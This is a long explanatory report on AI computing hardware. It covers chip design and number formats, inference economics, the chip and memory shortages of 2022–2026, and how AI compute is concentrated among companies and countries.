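Number formats can't get much shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, so rounding errors grow quickly, and the shared scales take up a larger fraction of the memory. Short formats are harder to use in training than in inference because each training step changes the parameters by tiny amounts, which rounding would erase, so developers usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters.

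Dally is more optimistic. In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, he expects further gains from simpler number formats and more zeros in the calculations. In a June 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he put the total gain at 5,000-fold in 12 years. He also cited a newer source of gains, joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Joining two pieces makes a chip faster but does not make each piece cheaper, so it may improve price-performance less.

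### Custom chips that can train

In 2018, custom chips mostly ran trained models, and Hwang expected training to stay on GPUs. Google's later TPUs kept the grid of arithmetic units but added 16-bit floating-point numbers with the same range as 32-bit ones, more flexible circuits for the steps between matrix multiplications, and fast links that join thousands of chips. Amazon's Trainium has a similar grid. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips.

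Custom chips became a safer investment because nearly every large customer began running the same kind of network, the Transformer. Hooker had cited an estimate that a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years, and Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Volume is no longer an obstacle for the largest buyers either. The example custom chip in the earlier calculation had to sell 25,000 copies to break even, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

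GPUs and specialised chips have become more alike, since Nvidia's GPUs already include tensor cores. Peake notes that dozens of other designs are in development, but only a few kinds are in real use.

### The software that ties users to a chip

A developer who changes chips also has to change software. Most researchers write networks in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a tuned routine for each operation. On Nvidia chips those routines use CUDA, the company's programming system, which dates from 2007. Two other tools make it easier to move:

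- XLA, Google's compiler, takes a description of the whole network and produces instructions for a TPU or a GPU. It can merge several steps so that intermediate results stay on the chip. It works best when the sizes of all the arrays are known in advance, because a change of size can force it to compile the program again.
- Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer write a routine in a language like Python by describing what happens to one block of numbers. The compiler then arranges the work on the chip. It began on Nvidia GPUs and now supports AMD's as well.

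Running a model on a new chip is easier than running it fast. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens per second with one model in February and 3,660 in May. Three changes to an open-source program had made the same chip 19 times faster, so a buyer in February would have greatly underestimated its potential speed.

Suppose moving to a rival chip takes ten engineers one year and costs $5 million, and the rival saves $1.50 per chip-hour. A company running 6,000 chips continuously would recover the cost in about three weeks. A laboratory running 100 chips continuously would need nearly four years, by which time newer chips would have replaced both models.

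Switching costs therefore burden small developers most, although they can wait for larger ones to share their code. The Transformer makes switching easier because a few routines perform most of its computation. AI agents may reduce the costs further by translating these routines, since a program can check that a translated routine gives the right answers and measure its speed. AlphaEvolve has already used such tests to improve GPU code.

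### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Running a language model involves two stages that place different demands on the hardware. The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache so that it does not have to repeat the work. It then writes the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache at each step.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and at 4 bits each they take up 500 GB. In the example, the model runs on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which together do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 4 bits and read 576 trillion bytes a second from memory. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

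1. **Arithmetic for reading.** One prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.7 milliseconds. Relating the tokens to one another brings this to about 1 millisecond per user.
2. **Memory for reading.** The rack fetches the parameters once for all the prompts, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. Storing a user's cache of 280 MB takes only 0.0005 milliseconds.
3. **Memory for writing.** The rack has to fetch the parameters again for each of the 1,000 tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share them. Fetching each user's cache 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds per user.
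4. **Arithmetic for writing.** This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

With 100 users, reading the prompts takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 of memory access. Writing the answers takes 50 of arithmetic and 918 of memory access. Operators can overlap the two, using idle arithmetic units to read new prompts while the memory is busy with other users' answers. The total time is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the memory access:

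| Users at once | Arithmetic | Memory access | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 766 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 users, each additional user lets the rack do more arithmetic with the parameters it is already fetching. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, and adding users slows everyone down. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this limit falls to 130 users, because the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length.

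Real racks are slower than their peak speeds suggest. After comparing its calculations with 111 tests of a nearly identical model, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed, and lose another 5 milliseconds at every step. That 5-millisecond delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens per second if each step produced one token.

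Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A single fetch of the large model's parameters can then yield several tokens. This can triple the speed of generating output, but it doesn't speed up processing the prompt, so the overall gain is between 1.6 and 2 times.

### Measuring chips by the work they do

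A chip's FLOP/s is thus a fair guide to how fast it processes prompts but a poor guide to how fast it generates text. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index expresses a chip's capacity for a fixed kind of work as a multiple of a GB300's. On work by AI agents, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

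A rough calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows how the gap can get so large. A 25,000-token agent session needs a cache of about 0.9 GB.

| | 8 H100s in a server | 72 GB300s in a rack |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Memory left after storing the parameters | 140 GB | 20,200 GB |
| Sessions that fit | 160 | 23,000 |
| Sessions per chip | 20 | 320 |

The model takes up over three-quarters of the server's memory but only 2 percent of the rack's, so each GB300 can hold the caches for 16 times as many sessions. Keeping those caches matters because an agent resends nearly the same conversation at every step. In the coding sessions collected for *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the cache already held over 95 percent of what the model needed to read.

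When the caches don't fit, the chips must process old text again. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by two vendors, WEKA and Nebius, in which this repeated work made up 60 percent of all prompt processing on an eight-chip server. Moving the caches to shared flash storage increased the server's output 3.7 times.

Memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Among the top Nvidia data-centre GPUs listed in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the fastest does 6,400 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the slowest, while the largest memory is 180 times as large as the smallest. Recent designs have put more emphasis on memory and data links. According to Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

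The index estimates performance, so it depends on the assumed workload and on good software. It rates a chip of the GB300's generation 1.9 times higher in a 72-chip rack than in an eight-chip server. Direct tests also show that the links between chips matter. Wing cites a measurement of the slightly older B200 in which the rack made each chip 4.4 times as fast on one model.

A single speed figure may also not reflect what users experience. In November 2026, the industry group MLCommons published tests of Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the tested system generated 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited over nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second, and nearly all received the first token within 0.2 seconds.

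### Chips built for fast answers

Some companies avoid the memory bottleneck by storing the parameters on the chip itself. Groq's LPU can move 150 trillion bytes a second, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, or about 19 times as many as a GB200. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip held 230 MB, so storing Kimi K2.6 would take more than 2,000 of them. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and fits 44 GB of memory on it, so storing the same model would take 12.

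The British company Graphcore had tried a similar idea earlier, mainly for training. Its 2020 processor had 1,472 small cores and 900 MB of memory divided among them, which suited networks made of many small, irregular calculations. Language models then became too large for this memory. GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each, would fill about 390 of these chips, compared with five of Nvidia's A100s. Customers also had to learn Graphcore's own software. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for less than its investors had put in.

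Groq and Cerebras found a better market in inference, where some customers will pay extra for speed. An answer of 65,536 tokens, the longest R1-Zero could write, takes 31 minutes at 35 tokens per second and about one minute at 1,000. The difference matters more for an agent that must finish each step before starting the next. Peake reports that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI and that Nvidia hired Groq's team in a $20 billion deal. Amazon announced its own faster inference system in December 2026, according to The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip*.

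A chip that serves each user faster usually serves fewer users at once. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), in which researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London compare GPUs with newer designs, reports that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. A large company can buy different chips for training, bulk inference and fast inference, but a small one that owns a single cluster still has good reason to choose GPUs.

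### Do Transformer chips hold back other designs?

Hooker's concern about specialised hardware has become more serious in one respect, because operations that cannot use a GPU's matrix units have fallen further behind. The matrix units were about 8 times as fast as the ordinary cores were at 32-bit arithmetic on the V100 of 2017, 15 times as fast on the H100, and about 30 times as fast on the B200. The start-up Etched has designed a chip that runs only Transformers.

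But most matrix units will work on any network that consists of large matrix multiplications, and researchers can sometimes adapt a new design to use them. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, summarises earlier text in a memory of fixed size, so it does not need a cache that grows with the text. Its central calculation could not use the matrix units. A year later, Gu and Dao restricted part of the mathematics so that the calculation could run on them, which made it two to eight times faster. Nvidia has since built language models that combine Mamba and Transformer layers.

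Both sides can cite this example. Mamba remained viable on chips tuned for transformers, but only after its inventors changed it. A less well-known team, or one whose idea was harder to adapt, might have given up.

Existing chips can also suit alternatives to next-token prediction, the usual way of generating text. Text diffusion models revise many tokens each time the chip fetches the parameters, so they use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle when there are few users. If these models remain rare, the chips are probably not the only reason, since well-tuned next-token prediction did slightly better than diffusion in Xu and colleagues' tests.

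The same pressures also shape Transformers. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache in a way that roughly quadruples the arithmetic for relating tokens to one another, because limited memory speed slows the model more than the extra arithmetic does. Chips now seem to influence the details of almost every successful design, but nobody has shown that they have kept a better design from succeeding.

### Did inference move to devices?

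Hwang expected cheap, low-power chips to bring inference to phones and cameras. Phones now recognise faces, sort photos and transcribe speech without a server. Self-driving cars and racing drones also run their neural networks on board, because a reply over a wireless link would arrive too late.

Language models have mostly stayed in data centres because phones have too little memory, and read it too slowly, to run large ones well. A good phone can read about 70 GB a second from memory. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 GB, so the phone could write at most about 47 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a chat. Kimi K2.6's active parameters alone take up 16 GB, which would limit the phone to about four tokens per second even if it had room for the other 484 GB.

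A phone also serves only one user, so it cannot share each fetch from memory among hundreds of people as a rack does. Since 2024, Apple has accordingly run a model of about 3 billion parameters on its phones and a larger one on its servers.

Agents and long reasoning have increased the server's advantage. NVIDIA cites a finding that a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. At 47 tokens per second, a phone would need 23 minutes to write an answer of R1-Zero's maximum length, and would use a lot of its battery. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that Google claims to process 1.2 billion tokens per second across its services.

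Small models are improving quickly, and Epoch AI expects them to match today's best models soon. Phones will therefore be able to do much of what people now use servers for, but users who want the strongest model available will still have to send their requests to a data centre. For language, custom chips have so far made inference cheaper in the data centres of companies such as Google and Amazon, rather than spreading it to devices as Hwang expected.

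## 2022–2026: Shortages of chips and memory, and how supply is shared out

Each generation of chips did more arithmetic per dollar, but demand for arithmetic grew faster. If a new chip does 1.5 times as much for the same price and customers want ten times as many operations, they have to spend 6.7 times as much, and manufacturers have to increase supply to match. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Yet that year many customers found GPUs sold out, and the price of renting the four-year-old H100 rose.

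### From design to data centre

An AI chip goes through five main stages before anyone can use it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS, explains how companies design, make and package the chips.

1. **Design.** Nvidia, Google and other designers spend a year or more on the circuits of a leading chip. They design it for one factory's manufacturing process, so they can't easily move the order to another factory.
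2. **Fabrication.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, builds up the circuits on 30-centimetre silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. Machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask to mark where material should stay or go. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns.
3. **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and running wires vertically through the silicon.
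4. **Packaging.** TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a silicon base that connects them, using a method called CoWoS. The H100 has one processor and six stacks of memory, one of which is usually switched off.
5. **Installation.** The finished chips need servers, a building, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's power draw at roughly twice the maximum draw of its chips. A million H100s, at 700 watts each, would therefore need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

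A processor is useless without memory, and a finished chip is useless without electricity. The stage with the least capacity therefore limits the total. In this invented example, the figures are millions of chips per year:

| | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Powered sites | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Twice as many processors | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
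| 50% more memory instead | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% more memory and packaging | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of processors here does not increase output. Increasing the memory supply by 50 percent raises output by only 22 percent, because packaging then becomes the limit.

The bottleneck has changed since 2025. That year SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, thought data centres were holding back growth. By early 2026 more sites were available and chip production had become the constraint. By mid-2026 SemiAnalysis expected financing to be one of the biggest obstacles, at least for companies that rent chips to the public.

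### How fast capacity has grown

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Its sales records for Nvidia and Google add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. Most of the increase came from the H100, as companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release.

Growth then slowed. Since 2024, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Vera Rubin systems by July 2026. In the next quarter they brought in $20 billion, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

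These estimates could be off by about half in either direction for a particular chip and quarter. They also count chips delivered to customers, some of which may not be installed in a data centre for months.

### Tokens supplied and tokens wanted

In May 2026 Epoch AI asked whether the world's chips could produce enough tokens to meet demand. To estimate supply, it imagined running Kimi K2.6 on every GB200 and GB300 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, with each user getting at least 35 tokens per second. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute.

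The demand estimate was based on programmers, who use AI most heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47 percent of developers in one survey used AI daily. If that share of all engineers matched Meta's or Apple's rate, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

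Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year. Tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold. If both trends continued from these starting points, demand would overtake supply after:

| Prompt length | Supply, output tokens per second | At the high estimate of demand | At the low estimate of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
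| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Already short | 10 months |

The range is wide and rests on shaky assumptions. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are. Much of the tenfold growth may come from small models, which need far less compute per token. Providers have also cut prices, which raises demand. On the supply side, Epoch AI left out 60 percent of the world's compute but assumed that the chips it counted were never used for training or experiments.

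Still, the gap between tenfold and 3.4-fold is large enough that even sizable errors in these figures would not close it. Supply may also grow more slowly than Epoch AI assumed in May. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of compute will eventually grow at that rate too.

Epoch AI expected prices for the largest models to rise while ordinary users moved to smaller ones, perhaps without noticing any loss of quality. Anthropic had already lowered its usage limits during peak hours and encouraged customers to work off-peak.

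### Rents go up

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. If rents had fallen in line with the 49 percent annual improvement in price-performance, the March price would have been about $1.44. GPUs offered without a contract were sold out because customers who had them would not give them up.

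Other measures also show rental prices rising, but by different amounts. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese sources who thought the rise had been more moderate. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reports that prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months.

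The rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May and then fell. According to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would return to that level. But the shortage continued, and the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. In Sarı's November index, the median on-demand price of the somewhat faster B300 was $9.32 an hour, though the index uses posted prices and is not directly comparable with the earlier B200 figure.

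Customers kept paying because the chips earned them more than the rent. Longport cites SemiAnalysis's view that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers stop renting. Even OpenAI ran short of compute, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects it was not pursuing as a result. This directly supports Hwang's claim that the supply of compute would limit progress (2), although he was writing about fields where simulation replaces data, and OpenAI's main business is language.

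### Memory for servers, phones and computers

AI chips compete with other electronics for memory. The same few companies make HBM and ordinary memory, and a production line cannot make both at once. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory. A GB200 rack with 72 GPUs contains up to 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory found in phones, in addition to its HBM. That is enough for about 1,400 phones with 12 GB each.

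SemiAnalysis estimated that by the first quarter of 2026, contract prices had risen about fourfold in a year for LPDDR5 and fivefold for DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. Longport describes how this quickly raised server prices, so the memory shortage also made renting a GPU more expensive.

The increase affects cheap devices most, because memory is a larger part of their cost. Suppose the memory in a $200 phone costs $20 and the memory in a $1,000 phone costs $50. If memory prices quadruple and makers pass on the extra cost, the cheap phone goes up by $60, or 30 percent, and the expensive one by $150, or 15 percent. Makers can avoid part of the increase by fitting less memory. But Hwang expected inference to move to devices (6), and fitting less memory would slow that move.

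### Who gets the chips

Chip makers and cloud providers have responded to shortages both by raising prices, which reduces demand, and by choosing which customers to serve.

CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Feedbagel. SemiAnalysis knew of only a few such companies still offering one-year rentals in mid-2026, and some of them wanted full payment in advance.

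Prepayment suits a cloud provider because it replaces a bank loan. Suppose a GPU and its share of the data centre cost $60,000, and a customer signs up for three years at $4 an hour. The contract is worth about $105,000, so a 57 percent advance covers the full $60,000. A customer renting 1,000 GPUs on these terms must pay $60 million up front. A start-up that needs them for only two months would use less than $6 million of computing at the same hourly rate.

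Companies can still rent compute, as Hwang expected, but the best terms now go to customers who can predict their needs years ahead and pay early.

Chip makers face the same choice further up the supply chain. Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity and memory long before it sells the finished chips. Shilov reports that its commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November 2026. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. A smaller chip company that wants the same memory or packaging can buy only what Nvidia and other large buyers have not reserved.

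Nvidia also affects which cloud providers can grow. In July 2026 it introduced revenue sharing and credit support for selected partners, including Sharon AI and Firmus (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model*). Nvidia's backing makes it easier for a small provider to borrow, and Nvidia gets a share of the later revenue from the chips. More companies may get GPUs this way, but Nvidia chooses which ones.

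Some cloud companies design chips, rent them out and train their own models. Google, which held the most AI compute at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI, has to divide its TPUs between its own products and its cloud customers. Renting TPUs to Anthropic brings in income, but it helps a competitor and leaves fewer for training Gemini. During a shortage, a developer that depends on such a company has reason to sign a long contract or buy its own chips.

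### Google sells its TPUs

Customers could only rent TPUs from Google until the seventh generation, Ironwood, which they can also buy. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting about 600,000 through Google's cloud. The next month Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google and supplies the finished chips, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

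Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The newer chips are also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Much larger orders follow. Companies now state them in gigawatts, the power that the finished installation will draw:

| Buyer | Chips | Amount and timing |
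|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPUs | 5 gigawatts from 2027, and a further 10 expected in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Its own design, made with Broadcom | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of 10 by 2029 |
| Meta | Its own design, made with Broadcom | 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 |

Most of these figures come from MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and Anthropic's 10 gigawatts comes from Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. Some are firmer than others. Broadcom described only the 1.3 gigawatts as OpenAI's contractual commitment for 2027, and it had received an order for one of Meta's 3 gigawatts.

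It is also unclear whether factories can make this many chips on time. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives forecasts of 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, and equates Anthropic's first million with slightly over 1 gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would take nearly all of the TPUs made in 2027, leaving almost none for Google, and Anthropic's 10 gigawatts in 2028 would take more than the whole forecast output. Newer chips will probably draw more power each, so fewer will fill a gigawatt. Google may also raise production again, since the forecast for 2026 had already doubled to 4 million. If these changes don't close the gap, some deliveries will be late.

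Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can pay for all this from its own revenue. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are working with Broadcom to finance more than 20 gigawatts for the two companies by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went to 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

### Do custom chips add to the supply?

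TPUs give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but TSMC makes the Ironwood TPU with its 3-nanometre process and packages it with CoWoS, which Nvidia's chips also need. When packaging is the bottleneck, a TPU uses packaging capacity that could have gone to a GPU.

Memory is a similar constraint. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and does 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while an Nvidia GB200 GPU has about 186 GB and does about 5,000 trillion. If HBM limits how many chips the industry can make, replacing GPUs with TPUs would leave the world's total computing speed about the same or slightly lower.

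Avoiding Nvidia's profit margin helps buyers who are short of money rather than chips. Peddie puts the full cost of owning a TPU server 44 percent below that of a comparable GB200 server, so the same budget would pay for 1.8 times as many servers. The savings do not increase the supply of wafers or memory, but they make it easier to finance more chips if factories have room.

Over several years, custom chips may indirectly expand supply. Large orders from Google, Anthropic and Meta give TSMC and the memory makers more reason to build factories, because the manufacturers no longer depend on one customer's forecasts. In 2026, however, custom chips seem to have affected who got the scarce parts more than how many there were.

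### Could a glut follow?

New factories and data centres take years to build, so companies order them on the basis of forecasts. If demand grows more slowly than forecast, everything they ordered still arrives, and some of it can sit idle. Suppose customers want 20 percent more compute than exists. Over the next year, supply grows 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimated, but demand grows only 2.5-fold instead of tenfold. At the end of the year, 12 percent of the compute would be idle, even though demand had more than doubled.

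Several things could slow demand that much. Better software might let small models do work that now needs large ones, or businesses might find that AI agents save less than they cost. Financing could also run short, as Epoch AI says capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. They can't do this indefinitely, and Epoch AI thinks their growth may later slow to the pace of chip production. If investors have paid prices that assume the faster growth will continue, they could lose money even if no chips sit idle.

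Credit support from chip makers increases the risk. If a cloud provider that Nvidia has backed loses its customers, Nvidia may lose a buyer and also have to pay the provider's lenders what it promised them.

The evidence in late 2026 suggests the opposite. Rents were still rising, and CoreWeave had signed contracts for A100s, chips from 2020, that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Owners who expected their chips to become worthless after four or five years were too pessimistic. But customers signed those contracts during a shortage, when even an old chip was better than none, so the contracts are weak evidence of what an A100 would earn if newer chips were plentiful.

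A glut would put companies that committed early at a disadvantage. If a company had agreed to pay $4 an hour for three years and the market price fell to $2 on the first day, it would overpay by about $53,000 per GPU. A start-up that could not prepay could then rent the same chips at half the price.

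## 2019–2026: Who can develop advanced AI

Two graphics cards were enough to train AlexNet in 2012. In March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion. Few organisations can pay for one like it, and the rest have had to find other ways to take part in developing advanced AI.

### Universities and the compute divide

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI. The researchers used trends at the other 47, in fields such as mobile computing, to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. They then compared this with what each group did publish:

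| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Ahmed and Wahed count a joint paper once for each group with an author on it, and firms worked mainly with elite universities. Large firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the gap to unequal access to computing power, which they call the compute divide.

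The evidence that a gap opened is stronger than the evidence that compute caused it. Technology firms also had private datasets and could pay far higher salaries, and they hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The study cannot fully separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of access to chips.

The hardware gap between companies and public institutions has grown since 2019. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 percent. The computing power of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them grows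 about eightfold in six years. The data covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but companies disclose less than public bodies do, so the companies' true share is probably higher.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, while universities still led in highly cited research.

### Which companies have the compute?

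Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mostly from these five companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

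| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), if installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers' share would be 38 percent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and their share would be 51 percent. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to programs that choose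 posts and advertisements, and to models for images or biology.

That share is likely to rise. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples:

| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

After that, the two companies could hardly grow faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

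Having the most chips has not guaranteed the best model. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, with 174 points to GPT-6 Astra's 169. The comparison is loose because Anthropic added much more compute between those dates. Some of it came from a competitor, xAI, which agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Chips on this scale seem necessary to compete at the frontier, but money, customers and research skill also affect who does best.

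### American and Chinese shares

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary with what they count:

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| AI chips since 2022, by the country where they ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025, without smuggled ones | | just over 5% |

The first row comes from Pilz and colleagues and the other two from Epoch AI. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips would raise the last figure to about 8 percent. The European Union is further behind, with one-seventeenth of the American total in Pilz and colleagues' data.

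American export controls are one reason for the gap. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it partly eased them by beginning to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Applicants had to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips, according to IFP, a think tank.

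Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that selling abroad would help American companies push back against Chinese rivals. Opponents feared that the sales would increase China's computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

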